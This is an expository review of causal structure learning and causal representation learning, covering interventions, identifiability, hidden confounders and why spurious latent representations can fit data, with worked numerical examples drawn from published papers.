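# Causal representation learning and structure learning: why hidden variables and nonlinear mixing allow spurious representations

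## What can be learned about cause and effect when every variable is observed?

Structure learning, or causal discovery, infers from measurements which variables in a system cause which others, and represents the result as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Causal representation learning is needed when the variables themselves haven't been measured. The data are instead pixels, gene counts or other readings that depend on the variables through an unknown function, so a method has to recover both the variables and the graph.

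Structure learning and causal representation learning differ even with only two variables. If a researcher can measure both variables, sees that they vary together, and can rule out a third variable that influences both, one experiment on either shows which causes which. If the researcher observes only an unknown function of the two, the same experiment is not enough, because other pairs of variables with other graphs can explain the same data (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023, *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*).

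The number of storks in a European country is a reasonable predictor of its birth rate, and a statistical model fitted to the two figures will keep predicting well as long as conditions stay the same. But the model cannot predict how the birth rate would change if a government bred more storks. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) lists the possible explanations for the correlation: storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or something else, such as economic development, drives both. Observational data, meaning data collected without interfering in the system, cannot separate these explanations without added assumptions.

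### Structural causal models, graphs and mechanisms

The usual formal object is the structural causal model. It consists of variables V1, …, Vn and one assignment for each:

Vi := gi(parents of Vi, Ui)

Here the parents of Vi are its direct causes, gi is a function, and Ui is a noise term for everything else that affects Vi. The noise terms are independent of one another. Squires and Uhler's review *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) illustrates this with a family of mice, described by five variables with one assignment each. A coin flip decides whether both parents carry a genetic modification for extra weight. The father weighs 25 grams, plus 2 if modified, plus noise, and the mother weighs 20 grams, plus 2 if modified, plus noise. Their offspring weighs the average of its parents' weights plus noise, and the offspring's offspring weighs what its parent weighs plus noise.

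A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from the modification to the father and mother, from each of them to the offspring, and from the offspring to the last generation. This is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its links have a direction and that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Acyclicity is natural for variables that each belong to a moment in time, since causes precede effects, but less natural for averages of a system in equilibrium, where feedback loops are common.

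A model of this kind fixes a probability distribution over all the variables, and the distribution splits along the graph:

p(v1, …, vn) = p(v1 | parents of v1) × … × p(vn | parents of vn)

Each factor is a mechanism, the rule by which one variable responds to its direct causes. If V1 causes V2, the product is p(v1) p(v2 | v1). The same joint distribution can also be written as p(v2) p(v1 | v2), so the formula alone does not reveal the causal direction. The two factorisations behave differently when something changes. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of altitude and average temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitude, p(altitude), differs between the two countries, but p(temperature | altitude) is about the same in both because the same physics produces it. In the reverse factorisation, p(temperature) and p(altitude | temperature) both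 change. Schölkopf and colleagues generalise this into a principle of independent mechanisms, which says that a change to one mechanism leaves the others as they were.

An intervention is a deliberate change of this sort that replaces the assignments of one or more variables, called its targets, and leaves the others alone. Only the targets' factors in the product change. Interventions come in several strengths, which the mouse example again illustrates.

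- A **soft intervention** changes how the target depends on its causes without removing the dependence. If a gene edit makes the offspring ten grams lighter than it would otherwise be, heavier parents still have heavier offspring.
- A **perfect intervention** cuts the target off from its causes and gives it a new distribution, for instance if a breeder could assign each offspring a weight by lottery.
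- A **do-intervention** is the special case of a perfect one with nothing random left: every offspring weighs exactly 15 grams.

Schölkopf and colleagues call an intervention "perfect" only if it sets a variable to a constant, whereas Squires and Uhler let a perfectly intervened variable stay random. Soft interventions are more realistic in biology. *Near-Optimal Multi-Perturbation Experimental Design for Causal Structure Learning*, a 2021 paper on choosing experiments, gives the example of a gene knockdown, which reduces a gene's expression without setting it to zero. *SCOUT* (2026), a method for systems with feedback, distinguishes soft interventions that shift the mean of a variable's noise, change the noise's scale, or change the function that links the variable to its causes.

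To infer a causal graph from data, researchers use the independences that the graph implies. For instance, once an observer knows the offspring's weight, the grandparents' weights add nothing to a prediction of the last generation's. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that the data show only the independences the graph implies. It can fail when influences cancel. Let V2 = 2V1 + U2, V3 = V1 + U3 and V4 = V2 − 2V3 + U4. Then V1 affects V4 along two routes, with effects of +2 and −2, so V4 = U2 − 2U3 + U4, which does not depend on V1. A test for association between V1 and V4 would find none, and a researcher who trusted it would leave V1 out of V4's causes.

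Exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients come from a continuous distribution, which is why most authors accept the faithfulness assumption. Squires and Uhler point out, however, that in practice researchers have only a sample from the true distribution, and in a small sample a near cancellation looks just like an exact one. A stronger version of faithfulness also excludes near cancellations, but the set of models that violate it can be large.

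A feature of a model is identifiable if the data distributions determine it, up to a stated set of harmless ambiguities. Suppose the data follow N(a + b, 1), a normal distribution with mean a + b and variance 1. Unlimited data would determine the sum a + b but not a itself. Because identifiability concerns what infinite data could determine, a larger sample or a better algorithm can't make a feature identifiable. Only a new kind of data or a new assumption can.

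### Why observation leaves the direction open

Take two measured variables where V1 causes V2:

V1 ~ N(0,1), V2 = V1 + U2, U2 ~ N(0,1)

V1 has variance 1, V2 has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and their covariance is 1. Now take a model with the arrow reversed:

V2 ~ N(0,2), V1 = V2/2 + W, W ~ N(0,1/2)

V2 has variance 2 by construction. V1 has variance 2/4 + 1/2 = 1, and the covariance is 2/2 = 1. In both models, V1 and V2 are jointly normal with mean zero, and means, variances and covariances determine a normal distribution. The two models therefore produce the same distribution of data, and no statistic computed from observations of V1 and V2 can distinguish them. For any linear model with normal noise on two variables, there is another such model with the causal direction reversed that produces the same distribution.

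Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. V1 → V2 and V2 → V1 are equivalent because neither implies any. With three variables, the chains V1 → V2 → V3 and V1 ← V2 ← V3 and the fork V1 ← V2 → V3 all imply that V1 and V3 are independent given V2, and imply no other independence. In the collider V1 → V2 ← V3, by contrast, V1 and V3 are independent but become dependent once one conditions on their common effect, V2. For example, if either of two faults can stop a car, then among stopped cars the absence of one fault is evidence for the other. Squires and Uhler restate a classical theorem that two directed acyclic graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables, regardless of direction, and have the same colliders whose two causes are not themselves linked.

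Observational data on three or more variables can sometimes orient arrows. The PC algorithm, the best-known method of this family, starts by linking every pair, deletes a link whenever it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent, and then orients the colliders. This narrows the possibilities to an equivalence class of graphs that imply the same independences. The 25 directed acyclic graphs on three variables fall into 11 such classes. In enumerations up to ten variables, which Squires and Uhler report, the average settles at roughly four graphs per class, and a little over a quarter of the classes contain a single graph. But if every pair of variables has a direct link, there are no independences, and observational data cannot orient any arrows. Conditional-independence tests also require restrictions on the possible distributions, because a test that is valid for all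 distributions has no power to detect dependence.

### One intervention on two measured variables

Suppose an experimenter randomises V1 by drawing its values from N(0,4), independently of the rest of the system. If V1 causes V2, the assignment V2 = V1 + U2 still holds, so V2 now has variance 4 + 1 = 5 and covariance 4 with V1. If V2 causes V1, the experiment replaces the assignment V1 = V2/2 + W, and V2, which never depended on V1, keeps its variance of 2 and has covariance 0 with V1. The experiment therefore distinguishes two hypotheses that fit the observational data equally well.

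The experimenter could have randomised V2 instead. Under V1 → V2, V1 would keep its variance of 1 and have covariance 0 with V2, while under V2 → V1 it would have variance 1.5 and covariance 2. A soft intervention would also have worked. If the experimenter adds noise to V1, raising its variance to 4 but leaving any dependence on V2 in place, V2's variance rises to 5 when V1 is the cause and stays at 2 when it isn't. The distinction between soft and perfect interventions matters rather little when the variables are measured, because the experimenter can check whether V2's distribution changes, but it matters a great deal when they are hidden.

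The argument relied on four conditions that are easy to overlook: the experimenter measured both variables, she knew which one she had randomised, she had already seen that they were dependent, and no hidden variable influenced both.

The third of these matters because randomising a variable destroys information about its causes. If V1 and V2 are unrelated after V1 has been randomised, either V2 causes V1 and the experiment has cut the link, or the two were never linked. Only the earlier observation that they were dependent rules out the second possibility.

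When every variable is measured and each intervention targets a single variable, researchers need to be told the target only if the intervention leaves that variable's distribution unchanged. Suppose V1 causes V2, and someone shuffles the values of V2 among the samples. This is a perfect intervention that draws V2 from its old distribution, N(0,2), and it results in variance 1 for V1, variance 2 for V2, and covariance 0. A model in which V2 causes V1 and someone shuffles V1 gives the same three numbers, so a researcher with both the original and the shuffled data could not tell which variable causes the other without knowing which was shuffled. If the new distribution were N(0,4) instead, the change in V2's variance would reveal the target. Methods such as *SCOUT* learn the targets together with the graph.

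### A hidden common cause

The last condition fails in ordinary practice all the time. Let H ~ N(0,1) be a variable that nobody records, and let

V1 = 0.8H + noise of variance 0.36, V2 = 1.25H + noise of variance 0.4375

with no arrow between V1 and V2. The variances are 1 and 2 and the covariance is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the same distribution as before. Randomise V1 and V2 does not respond. The reasoning of the last few paragraphs would then conclude that V2 causes V1, and it would be wrong.

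A real effect and a hidden common cause can also coexist. If V1 is unchanged and V2 = 0.5V1 + 0.625H + noise of variance about 0.86, the observational variances are again 1 and 2 and the covariance is again 1. The table shows the predicted results of the two possible experiments under each of the four structures.

| Structure | Randomise V1 to N(0,4): variance of V2, covariance | Randomise V2 to N(0,4): variance of V1, covariance |
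|---|---|---|
| V1 → V2 | 5, 4 | 1, 0 |
| V2 → V1 | 2, 0 | 1.5, 2 |
| H causes both, no arrow between them | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| H causes both, and V1 → V2 | 2.25, 2 | 1, 0 |

If V2 responds when V1 is randomised, then V1 causes V2, even if a hidden variable H affects both, because randomisation makes V1 independent of H. V2 rises by 1 for each unit of V1 in the observational data but by only 0.5 in the experiment (bottom row), so half of the original association comes from H. If V2 does not respond, we can no longer conclude that V2 causes V1, because a hidden cause could explain the whole association. To tell these two explanations apart, the experimenter has to randomise V2 as well.

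Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013) state the general rule in *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*. If one assumes causal sufficiency (no hidden common causes), acyclicity and faithfulness, a set of experiments is sure to identify the graph if and only if every pair of variables meets one of two conditions. Either one experiment randomises just one of the pair and another randomises neither, or each variable is randomised in some experiment that only observes the other. Without these three assumptions, but with linear relations, every pair must meet the second condition.

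### How many experiments do N variables need?

To check whether one gene directly affects another, an experimenter could hold all the remaining genes fixed, vary the first and watch the second, then repeat this for every combination of values of the fixed genes. Doing this for every pair among ten genes with three expression levels each could take up to 295,245 experiments. Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines (2004), in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, proved that nine are enough. For any N above 2, N − 1 experiments that each randomise a single variable are sufficient to determine the whole graph, in whatever order the experimenter takes the variables. The proof assumes causal sufficiency, acyclicity, faithfulness and perfect knowledge of the independences in each dataset.

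Fewer experiments are needed because each one also gives information about the variables the experimenter leaves alone. Randomising V1 removes only the arrows into V1, so the data still show which of the other variables are directly linked. For example, if V3 causes V2 and both cause V1, an experimenter who unluckily starts by randomising V1 can still see that V2 and V3 are directly linked.

1. She randomises V1. Neither V2 nor V3 responds, so V1 causes neither. V2 and V3 remain dependent whether or not she conditions on V1, so there is a direct link between them, direction unknown.
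2. She randomises V2. V1 responds and V3 does not. V1 and V3 remain dependent whether or not she conditions on V2, so they have a direct link too.

V1 and V2 are each linked to V3 but do not influence it, so V3 causes both. V2 must also cause V1 directly, because the only indirect path would run through V3, which V2 does not influence. This recovers the complete graph without an intervention on V3.

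An experiment that randomises exactly one variable of a pair tests for an arrow from that variable to the other. An experiment that randomises neither tests whether the two are directly linked, and one that randomises both gives no information about the pair. A pair is settled by tests for an arrow in each direction, or by one such test plus a test for a link. Suppose N − 1 experiments each randomise a different one of the N variables. Any two of the randomised variables then get tests in both directions. The variable that is never randomised gets two tests with each of the others: one for an arrow from the other variable, when that variable is randomised, and one for a link, when some third variable is randomised.

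That last step needs a third variable, which is why N = 2 is the exception. Two variables can have no arrow between them or an arrow in either direction. One experiment cannot always distinguish these three structures, so two are needed in the worst case. Eberhardt and colleagues count passive observation as an experiment. This is consistent with the claim that a single intervention settles the direction between two measured variables, because that claim assumes the observational data are already available.

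In the worst case, even a cleverer experimenter cannot do better than N − 1 experiments. Suppose two variables are linked by an arrow and both cause all the remaining variables. An experimenter who has randomised each of the remaining variables knows that the two are linked but has no evidence about the direction, so she needs one more experiment. Choosing each experiment in the light of earlier results does not lower this worst-case number. Eberhardt and colleagues prove this by imagining an opponent who answers each experiment as unhelpfully as the earlier answers permit, so whichever variable the experimenter picks turns out to be an effect of all those she has not yet tried.

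Randomising several variables at once reduces the number of experiments needed. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, showed that log2(N) + 1 experiments are enough for N variables, with the logarithm rounded down, and that some graphs require that many. Their construction is equivalent to numbering the variables in binary and randomising, in the k-th experiment, those whose k-th digit is 1. Any two variables differ in some digit, so some experiment randomises one and not the other. A final round of passive observation is used to test for links. Eight variables therefore take four experiments instead of the seven needed when randomising one variable at a time, and 1,024 variables take 11 instead of 1,023. Seven variables take only three experiments, with no passive round, because the label 111 can be left out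 so that no variable is randomised every time.

The logarithmic lower bound on the number of interventions also applies when variables are hidden, because hiding variables cannot make the problem easier. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) uses this bound. If each intervention targets only one hidden variable, more interventions are needed, one for each hidden variable.

These worst-case figures assume ideal data, and Eberhardt and colleagues stress that they are combinatorial and leave statistical questions aside. The hardest graphs for their counting argument have a link between every pair of variables. Real search procedures also do badly on these graphs, because testing for a direct link means conditioning on many variables, and each extra one leaves less data for the test. Typical graphs are much easier. Squires and Uhler cite a computational study of random graphs in which fewer than four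 well-chosen interventions were usually enough. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) analyzes the share of arrows that remain unoriented when the experimenter picks targets at random. The expected share shrinks in proportion to 1/N in dense random graphs but need not vanish in sparse ones.

That analysis also replaces faithfulness with a condition better suited to experiments, namely that intervening on one variable shifts another's distribution by more than some threshold if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second. The condition does not involve conditional independence and can hold even when there are hidden common causes. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) goes further and uses no observational data. Its algorithm records only which variables change under which interventions. Randomising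 each variable once yields every ancestor relation, direct or indirect. To separate direct causes from indirect ones, the algorithm randomises a variable while also intervening on the other candidate causes, which can mean intervening on up to N − 1 variables at once. The algorithm thus avoids conditional-independence tests but brings back the extensive control that the 2004 argument avoided.

Hidden common causes raise the number of experiments needed. In 2005 Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N single-variable experiments, or 2 log2(N) if each can randomise several variables at once, always suffice to find the causal relations among N observed variables when there are hidden causes. Hou, Park and Li (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*, settled a version of the single-variable case that also allows selection, meaning that only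 some samples enter the data. They show that soft interventions on all N observed variables are sufficient and that N − 1 are not enough for some graphs.

Selection can mimic a causal loop. Suppose two genes each help a cell survive but are otherwise unconnected. Boosting the first gene lets more cells with low levels of the second survive, which shifts the second gene's distribution among surviving cells. Boosting the second gene shifts the first gene's distribution in the same way, so each gene appears to affect the other. Hou and colleagues use this mutual response to detect selection. They recover a summary graph whose edges mark ancestry, hidden confounding and selection, though it does not always determine the underlying graph in detail. Their method needs at most 2.5 N² statistical tests, whereas earlier methods could need exponentially many.

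### Direction from the shape of the relationship

The two-variable example above used a linear relation and normal noise, the case in which the causal direction cannot be determined from observational data. Under many other assumptions, it can. Suppose V2 = V1 + U2, with V1 and U2 independent and each uniform between −1 and 1. When V2 is 0, V1 can be anywhere from −1 to 1, but when V2 is 1.8, V1 must lie between 0.8 and 1. V1 therefore cannot be written as a function of V2 plus independent noise, because the spread of the noise would depend on V2. In the true direction, the spread of V2 around V1 is the same for every value of V1.

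Additive noise models generalise the idea to V2 = g(V1) + U2, with U2 independent of V1. In *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) prove that if every variable in a system follows such an equation then, under mild conditions, the observational distribution determines the entire graph and not just its Markov equivalence class. Their method, RESIT, regresses variables on one another and checks whether the residuals are independent of the predictors. Non-normal noise is enough to identify the causal direction when the relation is linear, but if the noise is normal, g generally has to be nonlinear.

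The linear model with normal noise remains the exception. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) notes that this model is popular in econometrics, sociology and psychology, but that its assumptions are often made for convenience and are not always realistic. One way to identify the causal direction in this model is to assume that all noise terms have the same variance. In the running example, the true direction has noise variances 1 and 1 and the reversed one has 2 and 1/2, so the assumption correctly selects V1 → V2. But whether the assumption holds depends on the units of measurement. If V2 is recorded on a scale that halves its values, the true direction has noise variances 1 and 1/4 and the reversed one has 1/2 and 1/2, so the assumption selects the wrong direction.

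Causal direction inferred from functional form is only as reliable as the assumed form. Montagna, Noceti and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery with Score Matching on Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise*, analyse how methods that assume normal noise in nonlinear models can reverse causal arrows when the noise has another distribution, and propose an algorithm that does not need this assumption. Unrecorded variables can also cause errors, even when they are not common causes. If V1 affects V2 through an unrecorded intermediate variable, and each step is an additive noise model, the overall relation between V1 and V2 need not be one. *Causal Discovery with Cascade Nonlinear Additive Noise Models* (2019) shows that the standard method may then fail to find the right direction, and proposes a model that allows for the missing steps.

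## What has to be recovered when the causal variables are hidden?

In the examples so far, the researcher had data on each variable she wanted to place in the graph. A biologist who studies gene regulation often does not. In a Perturb-Seq experiment, she disrupts chosen genes with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and then measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Genes tend to rise and fall in groups, called gene programmes. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, a review for statisticians, Moran and Aragam (2026) suggest treating such a group as a single causal variable. But no instrument directly measures a programme's activity. The biologist has to work out from the gene counts alone which programmes there are, how active each one is in each cell, and which programmes affect which others.

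Suppose two programmes have activities V1 and V2, and V1 drives V2. A cell's gene counts are then a long list of numbers X = f(V1, V2), where f is unknown. Von Kügelgen and colleagues state the general task as follows.

- The hidden variables V = (V1, …, Vn) follow a structural causal model with an acyclic graph G and independent noise terms.
- The observations are X = f(V). The mixing function f turns n numbers into d numbers, with d usually much larger, and it is smooth and invertible, so that X determines V.
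- The data come from several environments. All of them share f and the causal model, except for the mechanisms that an intervention has changed.
- Nobody tells the researcher which hidden variable an intervention has changed.

If f lost information about V, no encoder could recover it. If f could differ between environments, a difference between two datasets might come from the mixing or from the causes, and the researcher could only analyse each dataset separately. The condition on targets applies to CRISPR because, although the biologist knows which gene she edited, she doesn't know which programme the edit acts on, or even how many programmes there are.

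The formula X = f(V) ignores the noise in real gene counts. Moran and Aragam add a noise term, X = f(V) + noise, so a single cell's counts generally determine its V only approximately. With or without noise, a candidate answer consists of an encoder h, which turns each observation into learned variables Z = h(X), and a graph G′ over Z.

### Earlier work on hidden variables

Schölkopf and colleagues set out the programme of causal representation learning in 2021. They noted that most work on causality starts from causal variables that somebody has already chosen, and that choosing what to measure takes a good deal of prior knowledge. Structure learning had long dealt with unmeasured common causes, such as the H of the previous section, but there the variables of interest are measured, and H matters only because it distorts the relations between them.

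Methods for unmeasured common causes mostly look for conditional independences among the measured variables. In *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models*, Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2006) point out that one should not expect any when the hidden variables are common causes of everything measured. They wanted to learn about the hidden variables themselves, as a social scientist does when several survey questions reflect one attitude. Their method assumes that all relations are linear and that no measured variable causes a hidden one. It searches for pure indicators, which are measured variables that depend only on one hidden variable and noise.

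The search relies on products of covariances. Let X1 and X2 be indicators of V1, let X3 and X4 be indicators of V2, with coefficients a1 to a4, and let c be the covariance of V1 and V2. Then

cov(X1, X3) × cov(X2, X4) = a1a2a3a4 c² = cov(X1, X4) × cov(X2, X3)

The remaining pairing, cov(X1, X2) × cov(X3, X4), gives a1a2a3a4 var(V1) var(V2), which differs from the other two products unless V1 and V2 are perfectly correlated. If all four were indicators of the same hidden variable, all three products would be equal. The pattern of equalities therefore shows which measured variables belong together, even though V1 and V2 are unobserved. Once the groups are known, the method tests for conditional independences among the hidden variables and passes the results to an ordinary search algorithm. If every hidden variable has at least a few pure indicators, this recovers the graph over the hidden variables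 up to Markov equivalence.

Silva and colleagues argued against a textbook view that learning the relations between hidden variables requires such strong assumptions that it may no longer be scientifically useful. That view was too pessimistic for their setting, but the setting is narrow. Pixels rarely make good pure indicators, because a pixel's brightness depends on the object's position and colour and on the lighting. Intervening on a pixel is also not meaningful, whereas rotating the object is a valid intervention on a hidden variable. Much of the newer work therefore drops the assumptions of pure indicators and linearity and compares data from different environments instead.

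Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, classify related problems by what the researcher observes and what she wants to recover. The table extends their comparison to older work on hidden variables.

| Problem | Observed | Wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Structure learning | The causal variables | Their graph |
| Structure learning with unmeasured common causes | Some of the causal variables | Relations among the observed ones |
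| Linear latent variable models (Silva and colleagues) | Indicators, some of them pure | The hidden variables behind them and their graph, up to Markov equivalence |
| Independent component analysis | Mixtures | Independent sources, with no graph |
| Causal representation learning | Mixtures, usually from several environments | The causal variables and their graph |

### The best answer the data can give

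Nobody has measured V1 or V2, so nothing in the data says which programme should carry the label 1, or in what units to express its activity. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore count a candidate (h, G′) as correct if it matches the truth up to these two choices. Formally, there must be a relabelling π of the variables and smooth invertible functions ψ1, …, ψn, one for each variable, such that

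Vi = ψi(Zπ(i)) for every i

and G′ must have an arrow from Zπ(i) to Zπ(j) exactly when G has an arrow from Vi to Vj.

If V1 causes V2, then Z1 = −3V2 and Z2 = V1 + V1³ with the arrow Z2 → Z1 is a correct answer. The labels are swapped, V2 is rescaled with its sign reversed, and V1 is transformed nonlinearly, but each learned variable is still an invertible function of one true variable alone. Z1 = V1 and Z2 = V1 + V2 is not correct, because Z2 mixes the two true variables. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, also describe a weaker standard, which they consider often more realistic. It requires only that groups of variables be separated from one another, so the variables within a group can stay mixed.

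One might hope that more experiments would settle the units. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no intervention on the hidden variables can do so. Take the case where the labels already agree, so that Vi = ψi(Zi). When a variable is rescaled, its probability density changes by the local stretching factor, which is the absolute value of the derivative ψi′. Since every variable has its own function, the matrix of derivatives is diagonal and its determinant is the product of the separate factors, so each factor attaches to its own mechanism:

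q(zi | parents of zi) = p(ψi(zi) | ψ(parents of zi)) × |ψi′(zi)|

Here p is the mechanism of Vi and q is the mechanism of Zi. If an experiment replaces p with a new mechanism p̃, substituting p̃ into the same formula gives a new mechanism q̃ for Zi. The mechanisms of all the other variables stay the same, and passing the new distribution of Z through the learned mixing function, the inverse of h, gives exactly the distribution of X that the experiment produced. Every intervention on V therefore has a counterpart on Z with the same number of targets. If the intervention is perfect, so is its counterpart, because q̃ does not depend on the parents when p̃ does not.

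In the running example, V1 ~ N(0,1) and V2 = V1 + U2 with U2 ~ N(0,1). Let Z1 = V1 and Z2 = −3V2. Then V2 given V1 follows N(v1, 1), and Z2 given Z1 follows N(−3z1, 9). An experiment that draws V2 from N(0,4) also draws Z2 from N(0,36). The two descriptions give the same gene counts in every cell, so we cannot use the counts to choose between them.

The argument fails for Z2 = V1 + V2 because the stretching factors no longer belong to separate variables. When an experiment cuts V2 off from V1, Z2 still depends on Z1, so the experiment isn't a perfect intervention on Z2. Its data can therefore be evidence against the mixture, but never against the rescaled variable −3V2.

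### What makes a representation spurious

A candidate fits the data if the distribution of h(X) factorises along G′ in every environment, and if only the mechanisms of the supposed targets change between environments, in ways that the assumed kind of intervention allows. A spurious representation is a candidate that fits all the available data but does not match the true variables and graph, even after relabelling and rescaling.

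A candidate can have the wrong graph, the wrong variables, or both. Suppose the biologist has only observational data from the running example.

- With Z = (V1, V2) and the arrow Z2 → Z1, the variables are right and the graph is wrong.
- With Z = (V1, V1 + V2) and the arrow Z1 → Z2, the graph is right and the second variable is wrong.
- With Z = (V1, U2) and no arrow, which is the independent solution, the graph is wrong and so is the second variable.

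All three reproduce the distribution of gene counts exactly, but they differ from the true model in what they predict about new experiments. If the biologist treats Z2 = V1 + V2 as a causal variable and asks what happens when she fixes it at zero, the model predicts V2 = −V1 in every cell, which fixing V2 alone would never produce.

Whether a representation is spurious depends on the available data. A new environment can rule out a candidate that fitted all the earlier ones, and much of the field's theory is about which collections of environments leave no spurious candidates.

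A spurious representation is easily confused with a spurious correlation, which is a different problem. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) describes a vision system that fails to recognise a cow on a beach because cows and beaches rarely appeared together in its training images. The association between cows and their usual surroundings was real in the training data, but it is spurious because it breaks when conditions change, and new images are enough to reveal the fault. A spurious representation is consistent with every experiment the researcher has run.

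The coordinates of a correct representation can also be correlated. In the cow images, one coordinate would represent the animal and another the background, and the two would be strongly dependent in the training data. A classifier built on this representation could still rely on the background coordinate and fail on beach images, even though the representation is correct.

### The graph, the variables and the full model

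A researcher may want to recover the graph over the hidden variables, the value of each variable in each sample, or the full model. The full model also includes the mechanisms and the mixing function, and can be used to predict what X would look like after an intervention. Generating realistic data requires none of these. Moran and Aragam stress that generative models with entirely different inner workings can produce identical distributions, which is one reason generation has advanced so far without much understanding of the models.

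Recovering one of these targets does not automatically recover the others. Even if the biologist knew the true V1 and V2 for every cell, she would still face ordinary structure learning, where observational data determine the graph only up to Markov equivalence. When f is invertible, recovering the variables does give the mixing function, up to the same relabelling and rescaling, because f is the inverse of the encoder. When observations are noisy, a researcher can know f perfectly and still be unsure about the V of a particular cell.

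The graph can also be recovered without recovering the variables. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) shows this without assuming linear relations, normal noise, an invertible mixing function f or a known number of hidden variables. The result requires observational data and one perfect intervention on each hidden variable, though the targets can be unknown. It also requires that measured variables do not cause one another.

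The method uses only information about which pairs of measured variables are dependent. Suppose genes A and B respond only to V1, genes C and D respond only to V2, and V1 causes V2.

1. In the observational data, all four genes are dependent on one another.
2. After an intervention on V1, all four are still dependent, because V1 still drives V2.
3. After an intervention on V2, A and B still go together, and so do C and D, but neither of A and B depends on C or D any more.

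The sets that hold together in all three datasets are {A, B} and {C, D}, so there are two hidden variables. The two sets are dependent in the observational data, so an arrow links the hidden variables. Its direction is unknown, as in the shuffling example in the previous section, because we don't know which hidden variable each intervention targeted.

Jiang and Aragam call an arrow isolated if the cause has no parents and the effect has no other parent. They prove that when the intervention targets are unknown, isolated arrows are the ones that independence information cannot orient. Reversing one isolated arrow can make another isolated, so no direction is determined in a chain of three variables. When all three pairs are linked, independence information determines which variable comes last but not the order of the other two.

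This result depends on strong conditions about which measured variables respond to which hidden ones. Whenever two hidden variables are independent, some gene that responds to one must be independent of some gene that responds to the other. If every gene responded to both programmes, all genes would be dependent in every dataset, leaving the method no independences to use. The formulation of von Kügelgen and colleagues allows such mixing. The method could also infer a hidden variable that does not exist, because a set of genes can all be dependent on one another in every dataset without sharing a hidden cause. Jiang and Aragam exclude such sets if, for example, only one hidden variable has no hidden causes. If each hidden variable has a pure indicator, misleading sets can still occur, but the method can identify which sets are real.

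In Jiang and Aragam's simulations, with quadratic relations and pure indicators, the estimated graph differed from the true one by an average of 0.01 edges for two hidden and five measured variables, and 2.35 edges for four hidden and eight measured variables. So finding the graph gets harder quickly even in small systems. We also can't tell from the graph alone how active a programme is in any given cell. Jiang and Aragam leave that step to existing methods that fit deep generative models to a known structure.

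### What a correct representation can be used for

Even if the biologist's Z matches V up to relabelling and rescaling, she can't determine the size, sign or linearity of a causal effect, because these depend on scales that the data do not determine. Suppose raising V1 by one unit raises V2 by one unit. If Z2 = −3V2, the same experiment lowers Z2 by three units, and if Z2 = V2 + V2³, the change in Z2 depends on the starting value of V2.

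Von Kügelgen and colleagues look for causal quantities that do not depend on these scales, such as the strength of a causal influence. To measure the influence of V1 on V2, they compare the actual joint distribution with one in which the arrow is cut and V2 responds to an independent copy of V1, drawn from the same distribution, instead of V1. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is the average, over the actual distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. It is zero if V2 does not depend on V1.

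In the running example, cutting the arrow leaves V1 and V2 independent with variances 1 and 2. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the divergence is −½ log2(1 − ρ²). Here ρ² = 1/2, so the influence is half a bit. If V2 = 2V1 + U2 instead, ρ² = 4/5 and the influence is about 1.16 bits. Replacing V2 by −3V2 or by V2 + V2³ changes neither figure. The stretching factor again cancels in the ratio, because it multiplies the density of V2 both in the actual distribution and in the one with the cut arrow. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the influence is unchanged in this way for any number of variables.

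They suggest comparing influences across experimental datasets to detect changes in the hidden mechanisms. The biologist could, for example, compare healthy and diseased cells. But the measure also depends on how much the cause varies. If V2 = V1 + U2 as before but V1 has variance 4, then ρ² is again 4/5 and the influence is again 1.16 bits, although the mechanism of V2 is unchanged.

Some interventions also mean the same thing in V and Z. An invertible smooth function of one variable either preserves or reverses the order of its values, so it maps the median to the median. "Hold programme 2 at its median level" therefore describes the same experiment in both, and the full model gives the same prediction for the gene counts. "Hold programme 2 at 1.5" can describe different experiments, because 1.5 can correspond to different levels of the programme in V and Z.

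Someone also has to work out what each programme represents. Moran and Aragam separate identifiability from interpretability. The data can fully determine a variable that corresponds to nothing a biologist would recognise. To interpret Z1, the biologist would have to look at which genes respond to it and check whether they share a function.

### How many hidden variables are there?

Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the number of hidden variables, n, is known. Under their other assumptions this at first seems mild, because a smooth invertible f maps n variables onto an n-dimensional surface in the space of observations, and there are techniques for estimating the dimension of such a surface. For example, without noise, two gene programmes give a two-dimensional surface of possible gene counts, however many genes there are.

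The number of variables n has to include every common cause. When the causal variables are measured, a hidden common cause H is outside the system. When all the variables are hidden, this distinction blurs, because one can always add H to V and raise n by one. Assuming a known n together with independent noise terms therefore amounts to assuming that the researcher knows how many variables it takes to include every common cause.

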